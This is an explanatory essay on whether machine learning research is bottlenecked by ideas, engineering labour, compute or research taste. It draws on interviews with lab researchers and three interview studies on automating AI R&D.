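# Whether Machine Learning Research Ideas Are Abundant and Execution Is the Real Bottleneck

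## The claim that ideas are cheap, and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers work mostly by experiment. They propose a change to how a model learns (such as a different network design or mix of training text), write the code, train one model with the change and one without, and compare the two. Theory rarely predicts which changes will help, so the field advances by trying many of them.

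Many machine learning researchers believe that proposing changes is the easy part of their work. They say every team has more ideas than it can try, and that progress is limited by coding, debugging and the number of experiments their computers can run. The question now matters more in practice because AI companies are handing a growing part of their own research to AI systems. Software that writes code and runs experiments should speed research up a great deal if execution is the bottleneck, but it would mostly produce failed experiments faster if the shortage is in good ideas or the judgement to recognise them.

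### What researchers have said in public

Both camps can quote Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom, and co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2023, when Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how much of the work was tuning training runs and how much was coming up with whole new ideas. Sutskever called new ideas "a modest part of the work", important, but less so than understanding why a network behaved as it did and which experiment to run next. He added that a lot of time goes into new ideas as well, and that he didn't much like the framing. The transcript's heading for this passage, "New ideas are overrated", is stronger than what he said and isn't a quotation. Earlier in the same conversation, while discussing how AI might help with AI research, he had named "good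 ideas, good insights" as the bottleneck. When Patel asked which ideas he couldn't try for lack of better hardware, he answered that hardware was by and large not an issue.

In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a second interview from November 2025, Sutskever himself brought up the Silicon Valley saying that "ideas are cheap, execution is everything". He saw truth in it, but also in a reply he had seen on Twitter: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" He argued that from about 2020 everyone had invested in the same recipe, training larger models on more data, and that the result was "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

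Sutskever then named several bottlenecks, including ideas and the ability to bring them to life, which can mean engineering or computing power ("compute"). He said that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too small to convince anyone that the ideas worked. By 2025, he argued, computers had grown so much that proving an idea no longer took the biggest machine. He pointed out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs, the graphics chips on which researchers train networks. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, used at most 64 GPUs of that year, which he put at about two current ones. Patel objected that the transformer won the field over only as people validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. That is a sizeable concession, because a machine big enough to produce a promising result can still be too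 small to show whether the idea will work at scale.

Press coverage left out most of this back-and-forth. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*, a news report on the interview, ran under the claim that AI's bottleneck is "ideas, not compute", although Sutskever had said that both halves of the argument were true.

He also had a strong financial incentive to say that ideas are scarce and that the largest computers are optional. By 2025 he was running a start-up, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. SSI had been seeking money at a $32 billion valuation on the strength of a different technical approach. But he seems to have held this view before he had that incentive, since he also played down hardware in 2023, when he worked at a company with Microsoft's data centres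 behind it and had no such pitch to make.

In March 2024 Patel talked to two researchers who were closer to daily experiments. Sholto Douglas worked mainly on making Google's Gemini models run efficiently, and partly on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. Trenton Bricken worked on interpretability at Anthropic, trying to understand what goes on inside trained models. Douglas said that people keep long lists of ideas they want to try, and that the difficulty is narrowing down the list with very imperfect information, not coming up with ideas. He said Gemini's progress was limited more by compute and by "taste in terms of what the actual right thing to do is" than by engineering labour.

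A team can be short of skilled labour and still be unable to absorb more people. Douglas played down labour on the grounds that Google employs roughly 180,000 to 200,000 people, many of them fine software engineers, and could move hundreds or thousands of them onto the work if it were so valuable and engineering were what it lacked. But as he partly acknowledged, growing a research team is a hard organisational problem, and a code base that many people share slows everyone down.

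Patel then asked how much ten times the compute would help. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but on the usual definition (the percentage change in output for each 1% change in input) it is log 5 divided by log 10, or about 0.7. If the same relation held for smaller steps, doubling the compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast. Douglas offered the fivefold figure as an off-the-cuff estimate, but it implies that compute was very scarce.

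Bricken agreed that there was a surplus of ideas, but when Douglas said that engineering was not the main constraint, Bricken replied that this was true "for the Gemini team". He said his interpretability team wanted to keep hiring talented engineers, which he called a big bottleneck. The two answers are compatible because Gemini's experiments mostly involve training models, which takes chips, while Bricken's team studies existing models, which probably takes fewer chips per experiment and more custom code. The bottleneck may therefore differ between teams even within the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

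OpenAI's later research leaders describe a surplus of projects. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, for a research staff of about 500. The ranking guides who gets chips. Chen said the hardest decisions are about which projects the company can't fund for now, even though it uses more compute for exploration than for training the finished models. He also said that some of the best researchers "come up with a billion ideas", many of them not good, but that just as he begins to doubt such a researcher, a phenomenal idea turns up. Others excel at carrying out a plan that is already clear.

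A few months earlier, in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), a podcast by the venture capital firm a16z, Chen and Pachocki had said much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. They had found so many promising directions that the difficulty was comparing them. Yet they described their main research target as an automated researcher and explained this as "automating the discovery of new ideas". They probably meant discovery to include finding out which ideas work, since the target would otherwise be odd for people who think ideas are plentiful.

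Pachocki returned to the subject around March 2026 in a podcast interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was by then doing most of the company's coding. Compute could always have sped up many smaller projects a little, but OpenAI reserved a large block of it for the methods it expected to scale best, because "it's easy to spread yourself too thin". Internal models had also begun to contribute ideas, which he called minor but impactful.

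OpenAI sells Codex, competes with Meta for researchers (which Chen spent part of the interview discussing) and spends heavily on chips. It therefore has an interest in saying that its agents do the coding, that its researchers have plenty of ideas and that it needs more compute. These statements could still be true, and the awkward details, such as a chief research officer turning down colleagues' projects, are hard to read as advertising.

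Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now invests in and advises start-ups, gave the clearest example of execution being the bottleneck. In *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, he compared two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The earlier model, o1-preview, could not use tools such as web search while it reasoned, but its successor, o3, could. McGrew said everyone on the project knew while training o1 that they wanted this ability, and it took six months to build and release. The team already had the idea, so the time went into execution. But McGrew chose the example to show how easy the gains had been, and he expected the next steps to be "a lot less obvious". The example was also selected for its success, since he would not have mentioned an obvious idea that took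 six months and then failed.

These six people are well placed, and four of them have led research at OpenAI, but they are not a representative sample of the field. Interview studies that ask many researchers the same questions are a better guide to how common each view is. Still, the six people's comments show that people who seem to agree or disagree are often talking about different things.

### Four claims and a rival

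"Ideas are cheap, execution is everything" packs at least four claims together, and each could be true while the others are false.

- Candidate ideas are plentiful. A candidate idea is a proposed change or hypothesis, specific enough to test, whose worth nobody yet knows. The claim holds if teams have more of these than they can test.
- Good ideas are plentiful. A good idea is a candidate that yields a real improvement when someone tests it properly. The claim holds if a team that could recognise every good idea would still have more of them than it could test.
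- Skilled labour for execution is scarce. If so, another capable engineer, with no extra chips, would noticeably raise a team's output.
- Research compute is scarce. If so, more chips for experiments would do the same with no extra staff.

A rival to these claims is that selection is scarce, meaning that teams have the ideas, engineers and chips but lack a reliable way to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

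People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another. In the 2024 interview, Patel said that if he put a blank document in front of Douglas, Douglas would keep typing ideas for quite a while. That would show that candidate ideas are plentiful, but not whether one in three of them is good or one in three hundred. Chen's 300 projects don't show what share of ideas is good either. They do show that OpenAI has more candidates than it can fully fund, which supports the claims that candidates are plentiful and that compute is scarce. The effort that goes into ranking them suggests that selection is hard.

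Sorted this way, the speakers disagree less than their quotations suggest. Douglas, Bricken and Chen all say that candidate ideas are plentiful, and nothing Sutskever said contradicts them. Sutskever denies that *good* ideas, or at least good new ones, are plentiful, and he doubts that a shortage of compute stops anyone from showing that one works. Bricken says skilled labour is scarce, while Douglas says compute and taste are.

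Some of the remaining disagreement arises because people have ideas of different sizes in mind. A long list of ideas at Gemini consists largely of changes to an existing recipe. Sutskever means new recipes, of the kind that come along every few years. McGrew thinks even those are mostly in hand. He expects that someone looking back from 2035 will name transformers, large-scale pre-training and reasoning as the fundamental concepts, combined with the ability to handle images and other media, and nothing new since, though he added that he rather hoped to be wrong. Tweaks may well be abundant while new recipes are rare. If so, "ideas are cheap" is true for most researchers on most days, but not for the few decisions that set the field's direction.

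### One project, from hypothesis to result

A researcher at a frontier lab might suspect that a language model learns more if it is trained on the cleanest text last. This hunch is too vague to test. It becomes a candidate idea once the researcher makes it specific, by claiming that moving the cleanest tenth of the training text to the end of the run will lower the model's error on unseen text without using more compute. Ideation means producing statements like this, which may take an hour, or a week of reading.

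Selection is choosing which candidate ideas to test, continue or scale up, and researchers often call skill at it "research taste". Accounts of taste vary widely. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that he looks for beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain, all at once. Douglas's approach was to start from a known fault in the models, work backwards to what might fix it, and not cling to methods learned as a student.

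Everything from there to a trustworthy result is execution. The researcher designs a comparison between two small models that differ only in the order of their text, then writes a script to sort the text. After discovering that the script has silently dropped every document with an accented letter, the researcher fixes it, queues the two runs and restarts the one that crashes overnight. The runs use research compute, which is computing power for experiments rather than for a product's final training run or for serving its users. A team's experiment throughput is the number of informative experiments it completes in a given time. A run with the faulty script would not have counted, even though it would have used just as many chips. Labour, compute and the length of the runs all limit throughput.

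OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work more finely, into six phases borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate. Ideation falls partly under "design" and selection under "decide". OpenAI stresses that the steps depend on one another. Researchers have to design an improvement, write an evaluation for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs and add the successful changes to a main training run, and "a failure at any part of the research process can constrain the entire loop".

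If reordering the text makes no difference, either the idea or the experiment is wrong. In 2024, Bricken described the routine that follows as listing every possible cause and slowly working through them. Douglas thought most people would be surprised by how much of research consists of interpreting what went wrong. But the researcher has to stop at some point, and the list of causes can't determine when. Sutskever gave this decision as an example of research taste. An undiscovered bug may make the data contradict a correct idea, so a researcher who always trusts the data will drop good ideas. Sutskever said researchers keep going because of a "top-down belief" that something like this has to work. That belief can also keep a researcher debugging a wrong idea for a year.

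This stage also blurs the line between ideas and execution. Finding out why the run was flat is part of execution, because the result isn't trustworthy without it, but it also produces the next candidate ideas. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that understanding is the main activity and is very close to coming up with ideas. He described AlexNet's success on the ImageNet image collection as "a new understanding of very old things". If a lab hands all its execution to someone else, its supply of ideas may get worse. McGrew gave a related reason why OpenAI refused to separate researchers from engineers and called everyone "member of the technical staff". He argued that people who don't write the code can't understand the systems side of their own research, and he credited the work of Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most productive researchers, to looking very closely at the data and writing the code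 to collect it.

If the small model improves, the lab repeats the test on larger ones. Douglas explained why each of these steps is a gamble. Researchers draw a curve through results from several model sizes and extrapolate, but for some changes the curve bends, and a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. Each test costs more than the last, so the lab has more at stake each time it chooses which ideas to keep testing. The ideas that survive go into the main training run. The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that yield a real improvement.

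AI systems are taking over more of this sequence. An automated executor is a system that takes an idea in plain language, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns the result. In the interview from around March 2026, Pachocki said models would soon carry out a specific technical idea, but he did not expect any to act that year on an instruction like "Go improve model capability". By September, OpenAI reported a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still judged which ideas and results to pursue. That judgement usually begins with a written proposal. The ideation-execution gap is the difference between how an idea rates as a proposal and how the finished project rates. Where it is large, even experienced readers will pick the wrong proposals.

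### Hours spent and bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise research output most. Records of how people spend their time don't identify it. For example, a team's engineers might spend 80 per cent of their hours on code and have just enough time to prepare ten experiments a month, while its chips can run exactly ten. A tool that halved the coding time would free some hours, perhaps for more careful checks, but the team would still run ten experiments a month. With enough spare chips, the same tool would let the team run between 16 and 17, yet the engineers' time sheets before they got the tool would look the same in both cases.

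Choosing which projects to pursue is also easy to overlook because it takes little time. Ranking 300 projects takes a small fraction of the hours that 500 researchers work in a month or two, but it guides how they spend the rest. Chen's example is OpenAI's bet on reasoning models. The company committed to it more than two years before the December 2025 interview, when existing methods worked well and, by Chen's account, the bet was very unpopular. The idea was not new. McGrew dates serious work on it at OpenAI to 2021, and people outside the company had noticed that models answered better when told to think step by step. Building the models took years of engineering, and a decision that took little time directed that effort to reasoning rather than something else. This is a success story told by the company that made the bet, and it doesn't show how many of OpenAI's other unpopular bets failed.

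Bottlenecks can also change over time. OpenAI expects that as agents take over more tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill more of its researchers' time and become the important limits, and that compute may matter more as other limits ease. How much the bottleneck changes depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. For example, careful engineers can sometimes use fewer chips by learning more from smaller runs. When the elasticity is low, having plenty of one input does little to make up for a shortage of another.

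### Forty ideas and ten tests

A hypothetical example shows the dependence on selection exactly. A team has 40 candidate ideas, 2 of which are good, and enough labour and compute to test 10. For simplicity, we assume that a test always gives the right answer.

If the team picks at random, each test has a 2 in 40 chance of success, a hit rate of 5 per cent, so ten tests produce 0.5 successes on average. Doubling the tests to 20 raises the average to 1. Doubling the ideas to 80, of which 4 are good, leaves both the hit rate and the average unchanged. For this team, ideas are "cheap" in the sense that having more of them does not increase the expected number of successes.

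With perfect selection, the same team tests only the 2 good ideas, gets 2 successes and leaves 8 test slots idle. Doubling the tests just adds 10 more idle slots. If the number of ideas doubles instead, the team has 4 good ones and enough slots to test them all, so it gets 4 successes. Better selection alone has moved the bottleneck from tests to ideas.

Real teams fall somewhere in between. Suppose a team throws out some of the bad ideas, never discards a good one, and picks at random from the rest. The table gives its average number of successes.

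| Bad ideas the team can rule out | 40 ideas, 10 tests | 40 ideas, 20 tests | 80 ideas, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half (19 of 38) | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Nearly all (34 of 38) | 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| All (perfect selection) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A team gains from more tests when its shortlist is longer than the number of tests it can run, which here means it rules out fewer than 30 of the 38 bad ideas. If its judgement is good enough to rule out more than 30, it gains from more ideas instead.

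Selection is also an input. Going from random choice to ruling out half the bad ideas raises the average from 0.5 to 0.95, almost as much as doubling the tests would, and perfect selection quadruples it. So the random team's bottleneck may well be selection. It's hard to be sure, because a fair comparison needs increases of similar size or cost, and nobody knows what doubling a team's skill at selection would involve or cost. Even tests and ideas are hard to compare this way, since ten more tests might require a new cluster of chips, while forty more ideas might take an afternoon.

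The figure of ten tests does not distinguish between the limits set by labour and compute. Suppose the engineers can prepare 10 experiments in the period and the chips can run 15. Doubling the chips would not increase the number of tests. Doubling the engineers would raise it to 15, the most the chips can run, and the random team's average would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

The example also assumes that extra ideas are as good as the old ones. If the 40 new ideas are all duds, the random team's average falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because it is now less likely to pick one of the two good ideas, while the perfect selector loses nothing. Easily generated mediocre ideas, whether from people or machines, can therefore harm a team that chooses badly.

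The example also assumes that good ideas are rare. If 20 of the original 40 ideas were good instead of 2, ten tests would produce 5 successes with random choice and 10 with perfect selection. In both cases, doubling the tests would double the successes and doubling the ideas would add none, so the slogan would be true no matter how well the team chose ideas.

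## What interview studies of AI researchers found

Three interview studies published between August 2024 and March 2026 give a more systematic picture than podcasts do, because the interviewers in each study asked every participant much the same questions. The studies cover 38 people, though participants were anonymous, so a few may have been counted twice. The interviewers were studying how far AI could automate research and did not ask directly whether ideas are plentiful, so most of the evidence on ideas comes from remarks people made while answering other questions.

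### Eight researchers describe their work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes one-hour interviews with eight researchers and engineers. David Owen of Epoch AI found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals, looking for people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Half had experience with large language models at a frontier lab or a leading open-source project. The UK's AI Safety Institute funded the study.

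Owen asked participants to describe a typical day, then to say which of their tasks AI might take over within five years. Their answers fitted a cycle of four stages. The last column of the table gives Owen's summary of how easily AI could automate each task as of 2024.

| Stage | Task | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning, such as choosing a research direction | Harder |
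| | Detailed planning, such as adapting ideas and setting priorities | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| | Making existing code faster or able to run at scale | Unclear |
| | Debugging | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Unclear |
| | Monitoring training runs | Easier |
| Analysing results | Interpreting results and working out their causes | Harder |

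Owen's "designing experiments" stage consists mostly of writing and fixing code, so it belongs to execution. The "creating hypotheses" stage includes setting priorities, so the breakdown does not separate ideation from selection. Participants also moved back and forth between the stages. For example, when a prototype does not work as expected, researchers go through a smaller cycle of forming hypotheses about the cause and running experiments to check them.

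Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and creating hypotheses are extremely important. Owen inferred from their descriptions that this work takes little dedicated time, but could not estimate how much because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. All eight said that engineering and debugging are important and time-consuming. One participant, identified as P3, estimated that debugging takes about 70 per cent of coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails to work.

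In a shorter web version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen put this finding under the heading "Hypotheses are fast, implementation is time-consuming; both are crucial". But the time it takes to settle on an idea doesn't show how many good ones there are. A researcher who has one good idea a year, writes it down in an afternoon and spends eleven months building it would spend their time the same way as one who has fifty good ideas and builds only one. The afternoon also doesn't include the reading, failed projects and hours of debugging that led to the idea.

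P3 also said that the choice of topic has very high leverage, because an unimportant topic makes the rest of the project unimportant too. Yet researchers spend little time on this choice. If P3 is right, either they are making a mistake or more thought would not lead to much better choices. In the second case, they are limited by their judgement in selecting topics rather than by time.

Participants also differed in how much time they spent on execution. According to Owen's full report, the more senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing others, whereas the web version describes engineering as a core part of everyone's work, even at senior levels. Only two participants, who both worked on large-scale experiments, said much about running them. One of the two, P4, spent part of the working day filling in a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs.

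Forecasts differed widely. Two participants expected that within five years a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent would write the code and run it, which is in effect an automated executor. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. Two expected only modest help, and one of them, P1, thought a 20 to 50 per cent improvement from a coding assistant was an optimistic upper limit. All eight expected automation over those five years to centre on coding and debugging, not on creating hypotheses or analysing results. OpenAI has since reported evidence that writing code and running experiments are getting faster, which fits that shared forecast but doesn't settle who was right about how far automation would go.

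Owen then asked what would change if AI could do two jobs. In one, the AI replaces attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, then retrains the model and measures the result. In the other, it tracks down a timing error in GPU code. Five participants said that an AI able to do jobs like the first would speed up research significantly, and six said the same of the second. P4, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, thought the first ability would automate work that fills 60 per cent of working time. P4 would then work at most 2.5 times as fast (1 divided by the remaining 0.4), and only if nothing else, such as a queue for chips, delayed the projects. P8 expected the same ability to save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

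P8's deeper objection was that when researchers build something new, writing the code themselves and "seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of the research. They need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. One other participant raised a similar concern, which resembles Bob McGrew's reason for not separating researchers from engineers at OpenAI. If P8 is right, a lab that hands all its coding to machines may get results sooner but understand them less well.

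The objection is strongest for new methods. It applies less to P4's month of work on methods that other people had already published. Supervisors also hand ideas to their students and still come up with new ones, although most of them wrote a lot of code earlier in their careers.

P5 raised a more practical problem. If an agent tries a new architecture, its code breaks, and it reports that the task failed, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent implemented it badly. A lab with an unreliable agent would therefore lose some good ideas, and checking every failure by hand would use up the time the agent had saved.

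### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

Compute was a minor topic in Owen's interviews. Three participants mentioned it, mainly because labs might prefer to use spare chips for experiments rather than for running AI researchers. It was the main theme of a smaller study, for which Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They found the participants through their professional networks. The study, published by the research organisation Forethought as *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), centres on a thought experiment. Every employee of an AI company gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much mental labour. The copies run on their own additional chips, while compute for experiments and training grows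 only at its usual rate.

Each researcher picked a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years. Most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so extra labour would not bring enormous speed-ups.

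Forethought also compiled estimates for particular improvements. In the table, a figure of 2 means twice as fast. The last four columns mostly refer to the experimental part of a project, not the whole project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better use of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
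| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs | About the same as no bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

The headline range for the speedup in overall progress is 2 to 20 times, although Researcher 1 expected three years of progress to take two, a speedup of only 1.5 times. All of these figures are rough. Researcher 5's four specific gains multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet Researcher 5 expected overall progress to be at least three times as fast. Other gains might explain the difference, but the figures seem more likely to be quick guesses that nobody tried to reconcile.

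Even the most optimistic answer was that 900 times the labour would produce 20 times the progress. The calculation that gave an elasticity of about 0.7 for Sholto Douglas's guess about compute gives between 0.06 and 0.44 for labour. But a 900-fold increase is almost ten doublings, and the first would probably help far more than the tenth. With labour that abundant and compute growing as usual, compute was almost certain to be the limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that compute was more than 1.5 times as important as labour in 2024.

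The thought experiment is also a poor test of whether ideas or execution limit research, because the copies think up experiments, choose between them, write the code and analyse the results. If progress still falls far short of 900 times, something other than mental labour must be holding it back, but this result wouldn't show which kind of mental labour was scarce beforehand.

The interviewed researchers disagreed about how much could be gained by choosing experiments better. Those who expected small gains thought that many people were already good at it. One said that choosing close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another argument was that noisy data limits how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments are only a partial guide to future ones. On the other side, one researcher suggested that AI copies could read the entire literature,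 which no person can. Another thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest, and that the copies might pick more of those few.

The two sides may have different teams in mind. As in the example of forty ideas and ten tests, better selection helps a team that picks at random far more than one that already rules out nearly all the bad ideas, so someone whose colleagues choose well should expect little improvement. The question was also vague. It covered both choosing an experiment and designing it well, and one participant complained that "deciding what experiments to run" could mean several things.

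In the researchers' view, the bottleneck depends on an experiment's size. They said that coding time typically limits small experiments, so faster coding would let teams try many more ideas cheaply. Large experiments depend more on chips, and better code would save less there because teams remove most bugs at small scale first. Teams short of compute can run many small experiments instead, but these can miss methods that work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on small models could have wrongly rejected it.

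Leibowich and his co-authors warned that their sample was small and biased, and best represented researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. One participant doubted the premise, expecting real AI systems to be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own field

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used a larger sample and asked broader questions in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through searches for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics,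 and five worked at other companies or non-profits.

The 14 core questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how dangerous they would be. They did not cover how participants spent their time or what was holding up their current projects. Even so, 15 of the 25 participants distinguished between research ideation and execution, often expecting ideation to be harder for AI. Since no question called for that distinction, its frequency suggests that it comes naturally to researchers. For the same reason, the fact that the other ten didn't mention it is little evidence that they reject it.

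A skill that is hard to automate isn't necessarily scarce among people. Folding laundry, for example, is hard for robots, but most people can do it. The 15 participants also weren't all making the same claim, since some described ideation as creativity and others as research taste.

Two participants argued that AI systems can easily generate many ideas, and that the difficulty lies in validation, or telling the good ideas from the bad. A forecasting researcher at a non-profit proposed splitting the work into selecting experiments and implementing them. *TasteVal* (2026), a later test of AI systems' research judgement, uses much the same split. The AI under test only proposes experiments and interprets their results, while a fixed coding agent implements them.

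A doctoral student said validation might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre, a few have an enormous effect, and experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student thought AI models would struggle too, because they tend to learn what is typical of their data, not what is exceptional.

AI systems may be better at judging research ideas than the student's argument implies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites evidence that they sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will succeed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which Wen and colleagues had AI systems predict which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. But the student was mainly concerned with spotting the one idea in a thousand that changes the field, which is much harder than picking the better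 of two.

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Most of these comments concerned how far automated research could go in future. Some participants thought companies could overcome the compute limit by building more, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. But one scientist at a frontier lab said that human time "currently is a very key constraint on progress", and expected this constraint to disappear once models were good enough at evaluating their own answers.

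Interviewees also discussed whether AI still needs big new ideas, and their answers tended to vary with where they worked. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to remove. Lab researchers have the advantage of seeing unpublished results, but people who already believe in the clear path are more likely to join a lab, and labs need to impress investors. It is hard to say which of these explains more of the difference.

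Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. They did not sample at random. Severin Field alone developed the categories behind these counts, so a second reader might have counted more or fewer than 15.

### The claims compared

Taken together, the three studies say a good deal about labour and compute and very little about the supply of ideas.

| Claim | Owen | Forethought | Field and colleagues |
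|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate ideas are plentiful | No direct evidence | One reports a backlog of experiments | Two say AI can easily generate many |
| Good ideas are plentiful | No direct evidence | One expects large gains from several kinds of tweak | One says most ideas are mediocre |
| Skilled labour is scarce | All eight call engineering time-consuming | Coding time limits small experiments | One calls human time a key constraint |
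| Research compute is scarce | Three see it as an obstacle to automation | Most name it as the main limit | Eleven interviews mention it |
| Selection is scarce | Six stress planning and hypotheses | Opinions divide | Two say validation is the hard part |

The backlog is the best evidence that candidate ideas are plentiful, since one company had more experiments ready than it could run. The two participants in the 2025 interviews were describing the ideas machines can produce, not those human teams already have.

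The interviews offer even less support for the claim that *good* ideas are plentiful. Forethought's Researcher 2 came closest to supporting it, guessing that changes to architecture, data curation, optimisers (the rules for adjusting a model as it learns) and numerical precision could each bring a twofold speed-up. But those are broad areas, and someone would still have to find the particular changes that work. Another of the five researchers thought that once the easy advances had been used up, further improvements to algorithms would bring diminishing returns unless compute grew too.

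A much larger survey gives a different impression of compute. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed US researchers in 2022 and received 533 full or partial responses from a list of about 31,000 email addresses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia. It asked what people would spend money on first if their project's budget doubled. This question comes closer than anything in the three interview studies to asking people what their bottleneck is. About half (52 per cent) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would buy more or better compute. Respondents also reported turning down or abandoning projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

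This need not contradict the interviews, because Gelles and colleagues found an exception among people who already used a lot of compute, who did worry about getting enough. Forethought's five participants came from the companies that use the most compute. Most likely, labour was the bottleneck for a typical researcher in 2022, and compute was for many researchers at frontier labs by 2024.

The survey does not show whether execution was scarcer than ideas. Someone who wants to hire another researcher may want a better programmer, better ideas or better judgement, and the 90 per cent of respondents who rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to their most significant project could have meant any of these. Many respondents may have expected ideas to matter more in future. Only 31 per cent strongly agreed that better algorithms had driven the previous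 decade's progress, but 53 per cent strongly agreed that they would drive the next decade's. For compute, the share fell from 59 to 40 per cent.

### Memory, guesswork and dates

Small samples weaken all three interview studies, but larger surveys have not solved the problem of self-selection. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and it recruited others through its staff's contacts (METR, 2026). People who have thought hard about AI and research are the most likely to answer such invitations, and they may already have a view on what the bottleneck is.

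Participants also described from memory how they spent their working time, and nobody checked their accounts against records. In an early-2025 study of 16 software developers, METR found that they overestimated how much time AI saved on their tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. Estimating how much of a project was spent debugging is a different task, but it relies on the same kind of judgement. Errors in these estimates could well make execution seem like more of a bottleneck than it is, because people easily remember a week lost to a bug but may not count the months of reading that led to an idea.

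AI companies' questionnaires can have this problem too. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, employees estimate, in bands 20 percentage points wide, what share of their work involved AI a year earlier. Measuring time directly has also become harder. When METR tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The results therefore leave out tasks on which AI would probably help most (METR, 2026).

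Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to see how they spend their time. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho list more than sixty research tasks and suggest asking researchers how much AI helps with each. The answers would still be self-reported, but a question about one task is easier to answer than one about a whole job. METR asked its survey respondents to divide their working time by activity, but had not had the capacity to analyse those answers when it published.

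The interview findings may also be out of date. Owen's participants described work in 2024, when most AI help with coding consisted of suggestions that a person accepted or rejected. Codex was doing most of OpenAI's coding by around March 2026, according to Jakub Pachocki, and even the 2025 interviews took place before that change was complete. Engineering may have filled a researcher's day in 2024 but take up much less of it now, in which case planning, selection and waiting for chips would take up a larger share.

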